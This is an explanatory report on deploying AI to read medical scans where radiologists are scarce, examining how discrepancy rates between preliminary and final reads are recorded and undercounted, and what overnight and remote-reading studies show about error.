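# Deploying AI where expert oversight is scarce

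## Where expert checking is thin and why AI is wanted there

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, using X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from many X-rays. A technician can take a scan in minutes at any hour, but interpreting it is the job of a radiologist, a doctor with years of specialist training. Radiologists are scarce at night, scarcer in small hospitals and almost absent from large parts of the world. Software that reads scans, and language models that advise on diagnosis and treatment, could fill some of those gaps. But they also make mistakes, and places with fewer experts have fewer people who can notice them. Radiology is a good field for studying this problem because its hospitals have for decades let a less expert reader interpret a scan first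 and had an expert check the work later.

### One scan at 3 a.m.

Suppose a man of sixty arrives at a hospital at 3 a.m. with severe abdominal pain. An ulcer has eaten through the wall of his gut, and a little air has escaped into his abdomen. The air appears on the images as a small dark patch that is easy to overlook. Surgeons can operate before morning if somebody spots it, but otherwise infection spreads while he waits.

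In a teaching hospital, a trainee radiologist, or resident, reads a patient's CT scan soon after it is taken. The treating doctors act on this preliminary read at once. In the morning, a senior radiologist reviews the night's scans and issues a final read that confirms or corrects the first. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers three weeks of night shifts in 2022 at Nottingham University Hospitals, a British trauma centre with more than 1,300 beds. Eleven trainees wrote 993 preliminary reads that a senior radiologist then checked, including 79 written between 3 and 4 a.m., or nearly four a night. When a correction affected treatment, the patient's doctors received an alert. Another 21 scans were reported by an experienced trainee and had no later review. The standard measure of how well such a system works is the discrepancy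 rate, which is how often the two reads differ.

Academic hospitals have long left radiology trainees to work more or less on their own overnight, as Bruno, Duncan and colleagues describe in *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage in academic medical centers*. The alternative, keeping a senior radiologist on duty around the clock, has not replaced this model. In surveys that Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025) review in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, 38% to 43% of institutions relied on trainees alone for at least part of the time outside office hours.

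A small hospital with no trainees for the night shift sends the man's scan over a secure link to a radiologist elsewhere, an arrangement called teleradiology. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, note that non-university hospitals use it more, because they lack trainees and because few radiologists want to work rural nights. The distant reader may belong to a larger hospital. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* describes a German network in which one hospital's on-call radiologists write preliminary reads for their own hospital and eight smaller ones, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and through the day at weekends and on public holidays. In Britain the reader usually works for a company. Bailey, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) report in their *National audit of seven-day working care in radiology* that in 2018 teleradiologists covered urgent CT overnight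 on weekdays in 64% of the surveyed departments and at weekends in 67%.

The third place is a clinic with no radiologist and probably no CT scanner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts one scanner for every 25,000 people in high-income countries and one for every 1.7 million in low-income ones. The clinic may have an X-ray machine, and escaped air can show up on a plain chest X-ray as a dark crescent under the diaphragm, but no radiologist will look at the film at any hour. In Kenya, a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma, would often read it instead. Clinical officers frequently have to decide without a senior colleague to ask, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

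The first reader can miss the air in any of these places, but the places differ in whether there is a human backstop, meaning someone else who can notice the error and correct it in time to matter. A senior radiologist who finds the air at 8 a.m., five hours later, is a backstop for this man only if it is not too late to save him from serious harm.

### How a backstop can be weak

Sometimes few or no experts are available. *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* lists 144 radiographers, who take the images, and 15 radiologists, who can interpret them. Ten of the radiologists work in private practice and one at the university, leaving four in the public sector. Rich countries can have similar shortages. Shawn Tester of Northeastern Vermont Regional Hospital, speaking in a discussion that the American Hospital Association (2026) published, described a small radiology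 group that had served the hospital for nearly 50 years. Its principal is retiring and closing it, and the hospital had no replacement arranged from January 1, 2027.

In other places, someone is present but lacks the expertise. An emergency doctor can see an obvious fracture on a CT scan but may well miss a small pocket of air. Specialists have the same trouble outside their specialty. In the surveys behind *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?*, 40 of 49 children's doctors were satisfied with their radiology service in office hours, but only a third were satisfied with the on-call service. General radiologists who covered on-call hours were slower than trainees and misdiagnosed more of the children's scans. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to whether a person can check a particular scan.

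Sometimes an expert is available but lacks time or information. In a webinar excerpted in Diagnostic Imaging's *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (2026), the physician Raza Mushtaq said that a weekend on call may begin with 60 to 70 scans already waiting. Remote readers often lack information too. Earlier images matter because a shadow that was already there two years ago is probably harmless, while a new one may not be, yet only 63% of the hospitals that Bailey and colleagues surveyed gave teleradiologists routine access to them. Just 4 of 83 gave them consistent access to the patient's electronic record. For the hospitals' own radiologists reading from home, the figures were 87% for earlier images and 57% for the electronic record. Access may have improved since 2018, though the American College of Radiology had already recommended in 2013 that remote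 readers see the complete record.

The right remedy depends on which of these weaknesses a place has. A link to the patient's record helps a remote radiologist, but not a clinic that has no radiologist. A warning from an AI helps a hurried expert, who can check the area it flags and dismiss a false alarm in seconds. Someone who cannot judge the warning is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Aydin and colleagues list this bias among the drawbacks of letting AI make the first assessment of emergency scans.

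### How few experts there are

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, as Agweyu and colleagues report, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The gap is wider for radiologists. *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia* reports a mean of 127 per million people in the European Union, 1.7 in Ghana and fewer than one in several other sub-Saharan countries. *Closing the cancer imaging gap with pragmatic innovation* reports 93 per million in high-income countries and one per million in low-income countries. The two sources group countries differently, but in both the ratio is roughly a hundred to one.

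Rich countries have shortages on a different scale. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every British radiology department replied, reports 103 radiologists per million people, including trainees, compared with an OECD average of 128. It estimates a 32% shortfall in senior radiologists, up from 29% a year earlier. The shortfall is largest in the smallest departments, at 43% in small acute hospitals compared with 30% in teaching hospitals. Over five years, the senior workforce grew by about 4% a year in the larger hospitals and shrank by 1.4% a year in the small and medium ones.

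The estimate of need comes from the Royal College of Radiologists, which campaigns for more posts. Hospitals' spending on scan reading is harder to dispute. Their own staff read only about 62% of CT scans in contracted hours. Outside companies read about 28%, and paid overtime covers the rest. Outside companies, overtime and temporary staff together cost £362 million in 2025, more than twice the 2021 figure. An earlier count by the college found that 95% of NHS trusts and health boards sent some scans to private companies in 2024. Outside reading can also create work, such as double-checking the reports that come back, and 90% of the doctors who run departments worry about this extra load.

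In the United States, the time between a scan and its result has more than doubled since 2014, and poorer communities have been affected most, according to research covered in PhillyVoice's *Wait times for medical imaging results have doubled amid a radiologist shortage* (2026). Researchers at the American College of Radiology (ACR)'s policy institute expect the workforce to grow by about 21% by 2055 and demand for scans to grow by 17% to 25%, depending on the type. The ACR concludes that, on those projections, the shortage will stay about the same. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and practices with a rural site lose radiologists at a rate 16% higher than other practices.

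Training more radiologists is slow, and the countries furthest behind need to train the most. In Britain, it took 5.8 years on average to train a doctor as a radiologist. A Lancet Oncology commission projects a global shortage of about 725,000 radiologists by 2050, according to Radiology Business' *‘Cancer crisis’: Experts warn of impending global shortage of radiology professionals*. The projected shortage is 389,000 in Asia, 275,000 in Africa and about 2,000 in North America.

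### What AI could do there

The least ambitious use of AI is to sort the queue. A program checks incoming scans for signs of problems such as bleeding in the brain and moves the suspicious ones to the top of the list. A radiologist still reads every scan. On a weekend list of 70, this could move the man with the leaking ulcer from fortieth place to second. If the program misses his ulcer, he may wait longer than in a first-come queue.

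AI can also advise a person who then decides. It may mark a suspected fracture for a radiologist or, as in Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Kenya, comment on a clinical officer's notes. An AI error then does harm only if the person fails to catch it, so the amount of protection depends on what that person knows. Checking also takes time. One British radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slows down urgent stroke reporting because its output needs checking and is often wrong.

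Finally, AI can issue a report on a scan that no radiologist has looked at. This is called an autonomous read, and nothing in the radiology department catches its errors before they reach the patient.

British hospitals have adopted the more modest uses. In the 2025 census, 58% of departments had AI to help radiologists interpret images and 26% had it to prioritise urgent scans. AI has not relieved the shortage much so far. Among departments that introduced it that year, 28% thought it had made them more productive and 61% saw no difference.

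### The argument for a first read by AI at night

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Samir Rajpurkar argue for a bolder use of AI in the Fall 2025 issue of Trend, the magazine of the Pew Charitable Trusts. They imagine a 68-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department at 2:17 a.m. with abdominal pain. Her CT scan shows an inflamed bowel that may have torn, but the only radiologist on duty is covering three hospitals from home and can't read the scan until 4. In their alternative, an AI gives a preliminary read at 2:18, treatment starts at once, the plan is settled by 3, and a radiologist confirms the finding at 7.

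The Rajpurkars argue that radiologists can interpret such scans well but are not available when they are needed, and for a spreading infection or a blocked artery even 30 to 60 minutes can change the outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised nearly 1,000 AI tools for radiology, but most look for one condition each, and many look for the same few. A doctor whose patient has unexplained abdominal pain needs a system that can recognise dozens. The Rajpurkars propose that such a system write the preliminary read at night, at weekends and whenever the queue is long, with a radiologist always reviewing it afterwards. They call this "semi-autonomy" and say it fits within present rules. Under full autonomy, the AI would sign the final report itself, and they think regulators need time to build standards for that.

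They concede that no system in practical use could yet cover the full range of imaging as well as a radiologist. They also have a commercial interest, because they founded a company, a2z Radiology AI, to build such a system. Their example is an imagined patient for whom the AI is right, and the article gives no error rate.

In their story, a radiologist reads the woman's scan at 4 a.m. without the AI and at 7 a.m. with it. She gains an hour and three-quarters if the AI is right, but if it has missed the tear, an expert first sees the scan three hours later than without the AI. The proposal doesn't require that delay, and a hospital could keep the 4 a.m. read. But a radiologist covering three hospitals will naturally turn first to the scans that have no report, so until the review comes, the AI's preliminary read is in effect an autonomous one.

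The proposal also assumes that a radiologist will review the software's reads in the morning. That suits teaching hospitals and small hospitals with a remote reader. In a clinic, no one would do that review, so the same software would be fully autonomous instead of semi-autonomous, yet clinic patients stand to gain the most from a competent first read.

An imperfect AI can help patients most where the care they would get without it is worst. Those places also have the weakest expert checking, so more of the AI's errors reach patients there.

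To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program misses 5 leaks in every 100. In the teaching hospital the trainee also misses 5, so the program adds speed at best, and the morning review corrects some of the errors either makes. In the clinic the staff miss 50 on their own, so with the program 45 more patients would learn that they need a surgeon, even though no one there would catch its 5 misses. The clinic would therefore gain more from the program, provided it performed as well there. But the figure of 5 came from a hospital with good scanners and radiologists to check the answers against. On an old X-ray machine, with different patients and diseases, the program might miss 15, or 60, and a clinic with no final read to compare it with has no ready way to find out which.

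## How a discrepancy rate is produced and what it leaves out

A clinic with no final reads cannot calculate a discrepancy rate. A major discrepancy is a difference between the preliminary and final reads that could change the patient's treatment or outcome. The published share of preliminary reads with a major discrepancy ranges from 0.14% in one large databank to about 6% in some hospitals. One group of radiologists is unlikely to be forty times as careless as another. Much of the gap comes from how people find, grade and count discrepancies.

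### From a missed finding to a statistic

Suppose the trainee reports the scan of the man who arrived at 3 a.m. as normal, missing the air in his abdomen. For that miss to appear in a published rate, somebody has to read the scan again, see the air, judge that it matters and record the difference. Whoever compiles the statistics then has to find that record and include it. If any of these steps fails, the scan counts as a correct read.

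The second reader can miss the air too, because they usually have the first report on the screen, and a report that calls the abdomen normal makes them more likely to agree. *Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations* (Pfeifer and Dinh, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies of CT in adults, which found an overall major discrepancy rate of 2.4%. The rate was 2.0% in the 43 studies whose second readers could see the first report and 12.1% in the five that hid it. Five studies are not many, and the margin of error on their rate runs from about 4% to 29%, but even the low end is well above 2.0%.

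A remote reader's discrepancy rate could also depend heavily on the standards of whoever did the second reading. Pfeifer and Dinh's own study took place at a 400-bed children's hospital, where remote specialists read scans overnight and local radiologists rated all 8,778 reads the next morning. The local radiologists disagreed with 14.4% of the reads and thought 1.6% of the reads needed a change serious enough to alter the child's treatment. Individual radiologists' disagreement rates ranged from 4.8% to 32.8%, and their rates for serious changes ranged from 0.2% to 5.5%. Some of the variation in serious changes is due to chance, since most raters had checked only a few hundred scans, but the 5.5% rate was clearly higher than the rest. The remote readers did not differ significantly from one another on serious changes.

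Montgomery, Ahn and colleagues (2013) looked for discrepancies in 6,109 emergency CT scans that trainees had read first. They relied on forms that senior radiologists had filled in and on notes in the final reports, such as a mention of a phone call to the treating doctor. If a senior radiologist corrected a report without filling in a form or adding a note, they would have missed the discrepancy. They thought that any discrepancies missed this way were unlikely to be important, which is plausible but untested.

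The choice of denominator can also change the result severalfold. In Weinberg, Richter and colleagues (2015), *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment*, trainees reported 416,413 studies and senior radiologists gave 135,902 scores, of which 1.7%, or roughly 2,300, recorded a major discrepancy. Dividing those 2,300 by all the studies the trainees reported would give a rate of about 0.6%. The number of scores is the better denominator because nobody knows how the unscored reads would have been scored. But using it would overstate the rate if senior radiologists are more likely to score reads they disagree with.

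### How radiologists grade a difference

Many American radiologists grade each other's reads with RADPEER, a scoring system that the American College of Radiology runs. The examples below come from the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the original report | Both radiologists call the scan normal |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to matter to the patient | A 7 mm lymph node in the abdomen |
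| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to matter | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
| 3a | A finding most radiologists should make, unlikely to matter | Free air in the abdomen the day after abdominal surgery |
| 3b | A finding most radiologists should make, likely to matter | A small bleed between the brain and the skull |

The number rates how easily the reader should have avoided the error, and the letter rates whether the error was likely to matter to the patient. Missing free air on the day after an abdominal operation gets a 3a, because surgeons let air in when they open the abdomen. In the man at 3 a.m., the same miss would get a 2b or a 3b, depending on how hard the reviewer thought the dark patch was to see. The scale also covers false alarms. One 3b example is a skin fold on a newborn's X-ray that a radiologist mistook for a collapsed lung, after which doctors put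 a tube into the baby's chest.

Researchers who use the scale still have to decide which scores make a discrepancy "major". Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, applied it to 1,250 CT scans that trainees had read on call at a hospital in Pondicherry, India. They counted the 34 scans scored 2b and the 41 scored 3b as major, a rate of 6%. Someone interested mainly in the trainees' competence might have counted every 3, which gives 5.2%, or only the 3b scores, which gives 3.3%. Montgomery and colleagues, who used their own scale, point out that the literature has no standard definition of a major discrepancy. They counted only differences that altered treatment or risked serious harm, about 0.6% of their scans. Including cases in which the patient got the right treatment anyway, for other reasons, would have raised the figure to 1.1%.

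Graders disagree even with an agreed definition. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialist radiologists used RADPEER to score the same 25 discrepancies, and their agreement was "slight to fair", not far above what chance would produce.

Scores can also change after the reviewer gives them. RADPEER's software holds every score of 2b or higher until the department's chair or a committee reviews the case, and they may change the score. It is sensible to check harsh grades, but lenient grades are not held, so the chair or committee has more chances to lower the count of serious errors than to raise it.

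Some radiologists doubt that the scores capture every discrepancy. A committee of the College surveyed more than 300 practices that use RADPEER, and Radiology Business reports that 31% of respondents said their practice under-reported significant discrepancies, while 44% said it did not. More than half worried that a lawyer could obtain the reviews in a malpractice case. About half cited fears about being graded by their peers, and 35% felt awkward evaluating senior colleagues. Respondents also cited the time it takes to document a discrepancy as an obstacle.

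Two studies of randomly chosen scans suggest how much this could matter. In *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program*, 66 radiologists in a private practice had to review colleagues' reads of scans assigned by a computer. They completed 93% of the assignments, 29,044 reviews in all, and recorded a clinically significant discrepancy in 0.42%. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), a panel of outside academic radiologists reviewed more than 12,600 reads by 42 radiologists in five group practices and found significant errors in 3.5%. The practices and grading scales differed, so the eightfold gap does not measure leniency alone, but unfinished reviews cannot explain it.

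### The arithmetic of an observed rate

The serious error rate, *e*, is the share of first reads that contain a clinically important error. The recording rate, *r*, is the chance that someone later finds such an error and enters it in the records that a study counts.

In *N* reads there are *e* × *N* serious errors, and the records capture *e* × *r* × *N* of them. The records also contain some differences in which the first reader was right. Let *f* be the number of those as a share of all reads. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives

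observed rate ≈ *e* × *r* + *f*

It is an approximation, partly because *r* is an average. A large bleed in the brain is more likely to reach the records than a small mass in the pancreas.

If the serious error rate is 3%, there are 300 serious errors in 10,000 scans. That rate is plausible. The outside panel's figure was 3.5%, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an estimate by the radiologist Leonard Berlin that errors of all kinds affect 3% to 5% of everyday reads. This example keeps *f* at zero for now. If one error in twenty reaches the records, the hospital counts 15 and has an observed rate of 0.15%. If nineteen in twenty reach them, it counts 285 and has an observed rate of 2.85%. The readers and the harm to patients are the same in both cases. If nobody checks, the observed rate is zero, however accurate the first reader is.

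A recording rate of one in twenty can arise without a cover-up. For an error to be counted, someone has to do a second read, notice a difference, grade it, record it and include it in the statistics. If each of these five steps works 55% of the time, only about 5% of errors are counted. To count 95% of them, each step has to work 99% of the time.

### Why published rates run from 0.14% to 6%

The 0.14% comes from Virtual Radiologic (vRad), a large American teleradiology company. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly 5.9 million of vRad's preliminary reads, each followed by a final read at the hospital that had sent the scan. Under-reporting is an obvious possible explanation for the figure, but the figure alone can't establish it. Judging that requires knowing how discrepancies got into the databank.

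*Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* (Applied Radiology, 2021) describes a voluntary reporting process. A hospital's own radiologist who disagreed with the preliminary read could ask the company to review it, and the company's own quality committee then decided whether the discrepancy was major or minor. *Subspecialty-Specific Analysis of Discrepancy Rates of Examinations Outside of Radiologists’ Fellowship Training* (Roth, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) also describes client reports and a company committee. According to a later vRad guide, the hospital's radiologist enters the case on a website and proposes a grade. At least one committee member, who is also a practising vRad radiologist, reviews the case and marks it "No QA" if the original report seems correct. The radiologist who wrote that report must also respond and explain the reading.

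So if a local radiologist corrected the report, phoned the ward and moved on to the next scan, the databank would not have recorded the correction.

Earlier figures from the same company show how much the committee could remove. *Longitudinal Study of Quality Metrics* (Michel and Shields, 2010) counted 4.88 million preliminary reads from 2007 to 2009. Hospitals sent in discrepancy reports on 17,429 of them, or 0.36%. The committee marked more than a quarter of these (4,944) "No QA" and graded 2,844 as significant, or 0.06% of all reads. It classed another 4,493 as minor even though they had affected patient care. Michel and Shields, who both worked for the company, concluded that its radiologists were 99.8% accurate, a figure that treats every read without a discrepancy report as correct.

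Some of the complaints the committee dismissed were surely mistaken, and dismissing those improves the figure by reducing *f*. But the committee was judging its colleagues' work for a company that sells it.

Discrepancies are therefore probably under-reported, but the extent is unknown because none of these studies re-read a sample of the scans that drew no complaint. The rate may also be low partly because the radiologists are skilled. The company says it screens them carefully, and all 269 in the later databank had advanced training in a specialty.

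The German network described earlier is at the other end of the range. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* did not rely on people volunteering discrepancies. For 21 months, researchers compared each preliminary report with its final version and highlighted every difference, and two radiologists with more than 20 years' experience graded them. They judged 6% of the reports to contain a clinically important difference, such as a missed fracture or a wrong estimate of a stroke's age. Trainees had written 69% of the preliminary reports, so the readers were less experienced than vRad's.

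That difference in experience makes an American study a fairer comparison. At a trauma centre in Fresno, California, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco compared a teleradiology group's overnight reads with the hospital's own reads the next day. Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads* reports 32 major discrepancies in 550 CT scans, or 5.8%.

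| Study | What counted as major | Reads counted | How differences came to light | Major rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The company's committee graded it major | 5,883,980 | Hospitals chose to submit them | 0.14% |
| Montgomery and colleagues | It altered treatment or risked serious harm | 6,109 | Forms and notes by senior radiologists | 0.6% |
| Pfeifer and Dinh | The morning radiologist thought it would alter treatment | 8,778 | The morning radiologist rated every read | 1.6% |
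| Weinberg and colleagues | A major score on a modified RADPEER scale | 135,902 | Senior radiologists scored about a third of reads | 1.7% |
| UCSF-Fresno, in Diagnostic Imaging | The researchers graded it major | 550 | Researchers compared every pair of reads | 5.8% |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | RADPEER 2b or 3b | 1,250 | Uninvolved senior radiologists compared every pair | 6% |
| *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* | Two senior radiologists judged it clinically important | 7,209 | Researchers compared every pair of reports | 6% |

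The rates rise as the search becomes more thorough. They are lowest where a busy person has to volunteer a report and highest where someone uninvolved compares every pair of reads. Three other hospitals fit the pattern. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, relied on emergency doctors in Toronto to flag problems and got 28 cases from 18,185 images. *Etiology and disposition associated with radiology discrepancies* counted only patients who had already gone home and gives a rate of 0.2%. In Nottingham, where a senior radiologist checked all 993 scans, Dean and colleagues found that 5.6% needed a correction that altered treatment.

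The studies also differ in their patients, scans and readers, so nobody can say exactly how much of the spread comes from the counting method. But the ordering is hard to explain by skill alone, because the 0.14% and 5.8% rates both come from remote radiologists.

### When the first reader was right

The high figures are also hard to interpret, because a disagreement doesn't show which reader was wrong. The Fresno researchers attributed only 8 of their 32 major discrepancies to a misreading by the remote radiologist, and one of those 8 led to harm. In the formula, the observed rate of 5.8% splits into about 1.5% for errors by the first reader (*e* × *r*) and 4.4% for everything else (*f*). Emergency doctors at the hospital had suspected that the remote group was reporting disease that wasn't there and causing needless admissions. The researchers found only two such admissions, and the hospital's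 own radiologists over-read scans about as often.

This narrows the gap with vRad's 0.14% from fortyfold, using the 5.8% figure, to about tenfold, using 1.5%. If vRad's readers made serious errors as often as Fresno's remote readers did, roughly one serious error in ten ended up in the databank as a major discrepancy. That is a rough guess, since the 1.5% is based on only eight cases, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 3%, and scans from a trauma centre may be harder than average.

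We should expect a large *f* when the two readers are about equally good. Suppose each makes a serious error on 3% of scans, independently of the other. They will then differ on about 5.8% of scans, because either reader can err, and the first reader will be right in half of those cases. Both will err on about one scan in 1,100, and if they make the same mistake, they will agree and the scan will count as a success. Shared misses are probably more common in practice, because a finding that is hard for one radiologist to see is usually hard for the next, who has also just read that the scan is normal.

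Two competent radiologists can look at the same scan and disagree about whether a mass has grown since the previous scan, or whether the patient needs another test, without either having made an error.

Most studies treat the final read as the truth instead of checking which reader was right. Pfeifer and Dinh acknowledge that their figures therefore do not measure accuracy or error. Following up patients is a better test, because surgery or a later scan can show who was right, but it takes much more work and is sometimes impossible. Data protection rules required the German researchers to delete patients' identities, so they could not follow anyone up. As an estimate of error, their 6% could be too high, because the final read was sometimes wrong, or too low, because both readers sometimes missed the same thing.

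### What a low count means for an AI

Suppose a company installs the same program in a teaching hospital and in a group of remote clinics, and the program reads 10,000 scans in each. In the hospital it makes a serious error on 3% of scans, and the morning review records 19 of every 20 errors. In the clinics, which have older machines and different patients, it makes a serious error on 15%. Nobody there re-reads the scans, so an error is found only if the patient gets worse and has another scan at a distant hospital, where a doctor traces the mistake back and reports it. If this happens for one in 500 errors, the hospital reports 285 serious errors and the clinics report 3. Judged by these counts, the clinics look 95 times safer, even though a serious error is five times as likely there.

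These numbers are invented, but whatever the true figures are, a low complaint count from a place with little checking is compatible with both a very good program and a very bad one. A much smaller number of deliberate checks is more informative. If an independent expert re-reads 300 randomly chosen scans and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, provided the expert would have spotted them. Ten thousand scans without a complaint don't set such a limit unless somebody knows how often errors lead to complaints. vRad's guide includes a check of this kind, a daily random review of at least 1% of the company's final reports.

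Better checking will also raise the recorded rate at first. vRad now runs software on certain types of scan to look for specific conditions that its radiologists may have missed. If the software works, the company will find more errors even if its radiologists make no more than before. A regulator or buyer who compared sites on recorded errors alone would penalise the sites that checked most thoroughly.

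The same caution applies when people compare AI with human readers. Researchers usually test a program on scans for which they already have an answer, so they can count nearly all its errors. A program that makes serious errors on 3% of such scans can't be assumed to be twenty times worse than teleradiologists with a discrepancy rate of 0.14%, because most of the teleradiologists' errors may never have reached the databank. A disagreement between a program and a radiologist also doesn't prove that the program was wrong. As in Fresno, somebody has to go back to the scan and the patient to find out.

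## What studies of overnight and remote reads found

A discrepancy rate doesn't reliably show how often readers err, but comparing two rates can still show when they err more. Suppose radiologists make serious errors on 2% of scans by day and 3% at night, and one error in ten is recorded. The recorded rates will be 0.2% and 0.3%. Both are far too low, but the night rate is still one and a half times the day rate. The comparison works only if the same share of errors is recorded in both groups, and some of the studies below are weak on this point.

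### Time of night

Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues (2020), in *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments*, studied 32 fellows at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, who were radiologists training in a specialty after finishing their general training. Over four years the fellows read 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen or pelvis outside normal hours, and a senior radiologist reviewed each scan within 10 hours. The fellows made errors on 44 of the 2,195 scans they read by day (2.0%) and 240 of the 7,895 they read at night (3.0%). The difference is about one extra error per 100 scans, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.3 to 1.7. Twenty-two of the 32 fellows did worse at night.

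"Error" here means any discrepancy that affected the patient's immediate or later care, so it includes non-urgent findings. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) describes a 66-year-old woman whose scan a fellow read at 12:30 a.m. The fellow correctly reported gallstones but not the unusually thick lining of her womb. A senior radiologist added this at 6:30 a.m., and over the next six weeks it turned out to be a benign polyp.

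The fellows' error rate rose from 1.1% in the morning to 2.6% in the afternoon on the day shift, and from 2.5% in the evening to 3.7% after midnight on the night shift. Only the night-shift rise was statistically significant, though the day shift had far fewer scans. Both the hour and the time already spent working seem to affect accuracy.

Ruutiainen, Durand and colleagues (2013), in *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, examined 8,062 preliminary reads from trainees' 12-hour overnight shifts and found major discrepancies in 79 (1.0%). Their breakdown implies a rate between 0.7% and 1.0% in each two-hour block of the first ten hours, then 1.9% in the last two. After they adjusted for the type of scan and other factors, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high in those last two hours. The increase is based on only 23 discrepancies, and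 the true odds ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2. The number of scans a trainee read in the shift made no measurable difference.

These researchers could not tell whether the trainees were tired from ten hours of work or from being awake when the body normally sleeps. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) adds the possibility that people hurry to finish their work before they hand over. Aquino and colleagues report that a much larger analysis, of 2.9 million scans, also found that errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift.

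They also describe an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answers, so they didn't need a second reader to measure accuracy. Radiologists looked at 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them showing a fracture, once at the end of a nine-hour day shift and once at the end of a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift they were less accurate, even though they spent longer on each X-ray (36 seconds on average instead of 25). Their eyes took 14.9 seconds to land on a fracture, compared with 11.1 after a day shift. An experiment with 20 X-rays can't show how many patients this affects, but it suggests that the night effect in hospital records is at least partly real.

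### The night effect in 5.9 million remote reads

In vRad's databank, the difference between daytime and overnight major discrepancy rates looks very small. Zhou and colleagues divided the scans into common (X-rays, ultrasound and most CT) and advanced (MRI and CT scans of the blood vessels). For advanced scans, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common scans, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight.

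For advanced scans, the overnight rate is about 1.5 times the day rate, the same ratio as in Arizona, although the Arizona rates are more than ten times as high. If the databank captured only about one serious error in ten, as the comparison with Fresno roughly suggested, the 8 extra discrepancies per 10,000 advanced scans would represent about 80 extra errors, not far from Arizona's 100. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two studies cover different scans and readers, but it is what one would expect if remote radiologists tire like everyone else and the databank misses most errors at all hours.

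Each published risk ratio is the chance of a major discrepancy by day divided by the chance overnight, so a ratio below 1 means that days are safer. For advanced scans, the reported ratio is 0.66, close to the 0.65 obtained by dividing the raw rates (0.15 by 0.23). For common scans, the reported ratio is 0.57, well below the 0.93 obtained from the raw rates (0.13 by 0.14). The reported ratios come from a statistical model, which can produce a very different ratio from the raw rates if it adjusts for other differences between day and night.

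An easier workload at night can hide a higher risk of error. In an invented example, radiologists err on 0.20% of hard scans and 0.06% of easy ones by day, and on 0.35% and 0.105% at night, so the day risk is 0.57 times the night risk for both kinds of scan. But if half of the day's scans are hard and only one in seven of the night's are, the overall error rates are nearly the same, at 0.13% by day and 0.14% at night.

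Only a large change in workload could hide an effect that big, so the 0.57 depends heavily on the model being right. For common scans the recorded difference is small either way, at about 1 extra major discrepancy per 10,000 overnight reads using the raw rates and about 6 using the model's ratio. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping advanced scans for daytime where possible. That makes sense for scans that can wait, but many scans that doctors order at 3 a.m. are urgent.

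### Why some hospitals see no night effect

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, found no such pattern at Shanghai General Hospital. They examined 8,338 reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote during 19 day shifts and 18 night shifts chosen at random. Senior radiologists had corrected 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports. Correction rates also fell during shifts, from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.1% at night, whereas error rates in Arizona rose. The correction rates are high partly because the researchers counted any change that could affect treatment or "lead to controversy", and they acknowledge that they may have included some changes of style.

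Their closing summary calls the night rate "significantly lower", but their own test does not support this. A gap of three percentage points across 8,338 reports would normally be convincing. Here, though, the reports came from only 14 people, who differed enormously. One radiologist's correction rate was 14 points lower at night than by day, and another's was 13 points higher. Once the analysis treats reports by the same person as related, chance could easily explain the gap. (The test behind the falling rates within shifts made no such allowance, so those results are shakier than they look.)

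Wu and colleagues suggest that a lighter load and enforced rest protected the night staff. The junior radiologists reported 26 scans an hour by day, 20 at night and 10 after 2 a.m. They had 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after it, and could not work more than 12 hours in a row. They may also have been interrupted less often.

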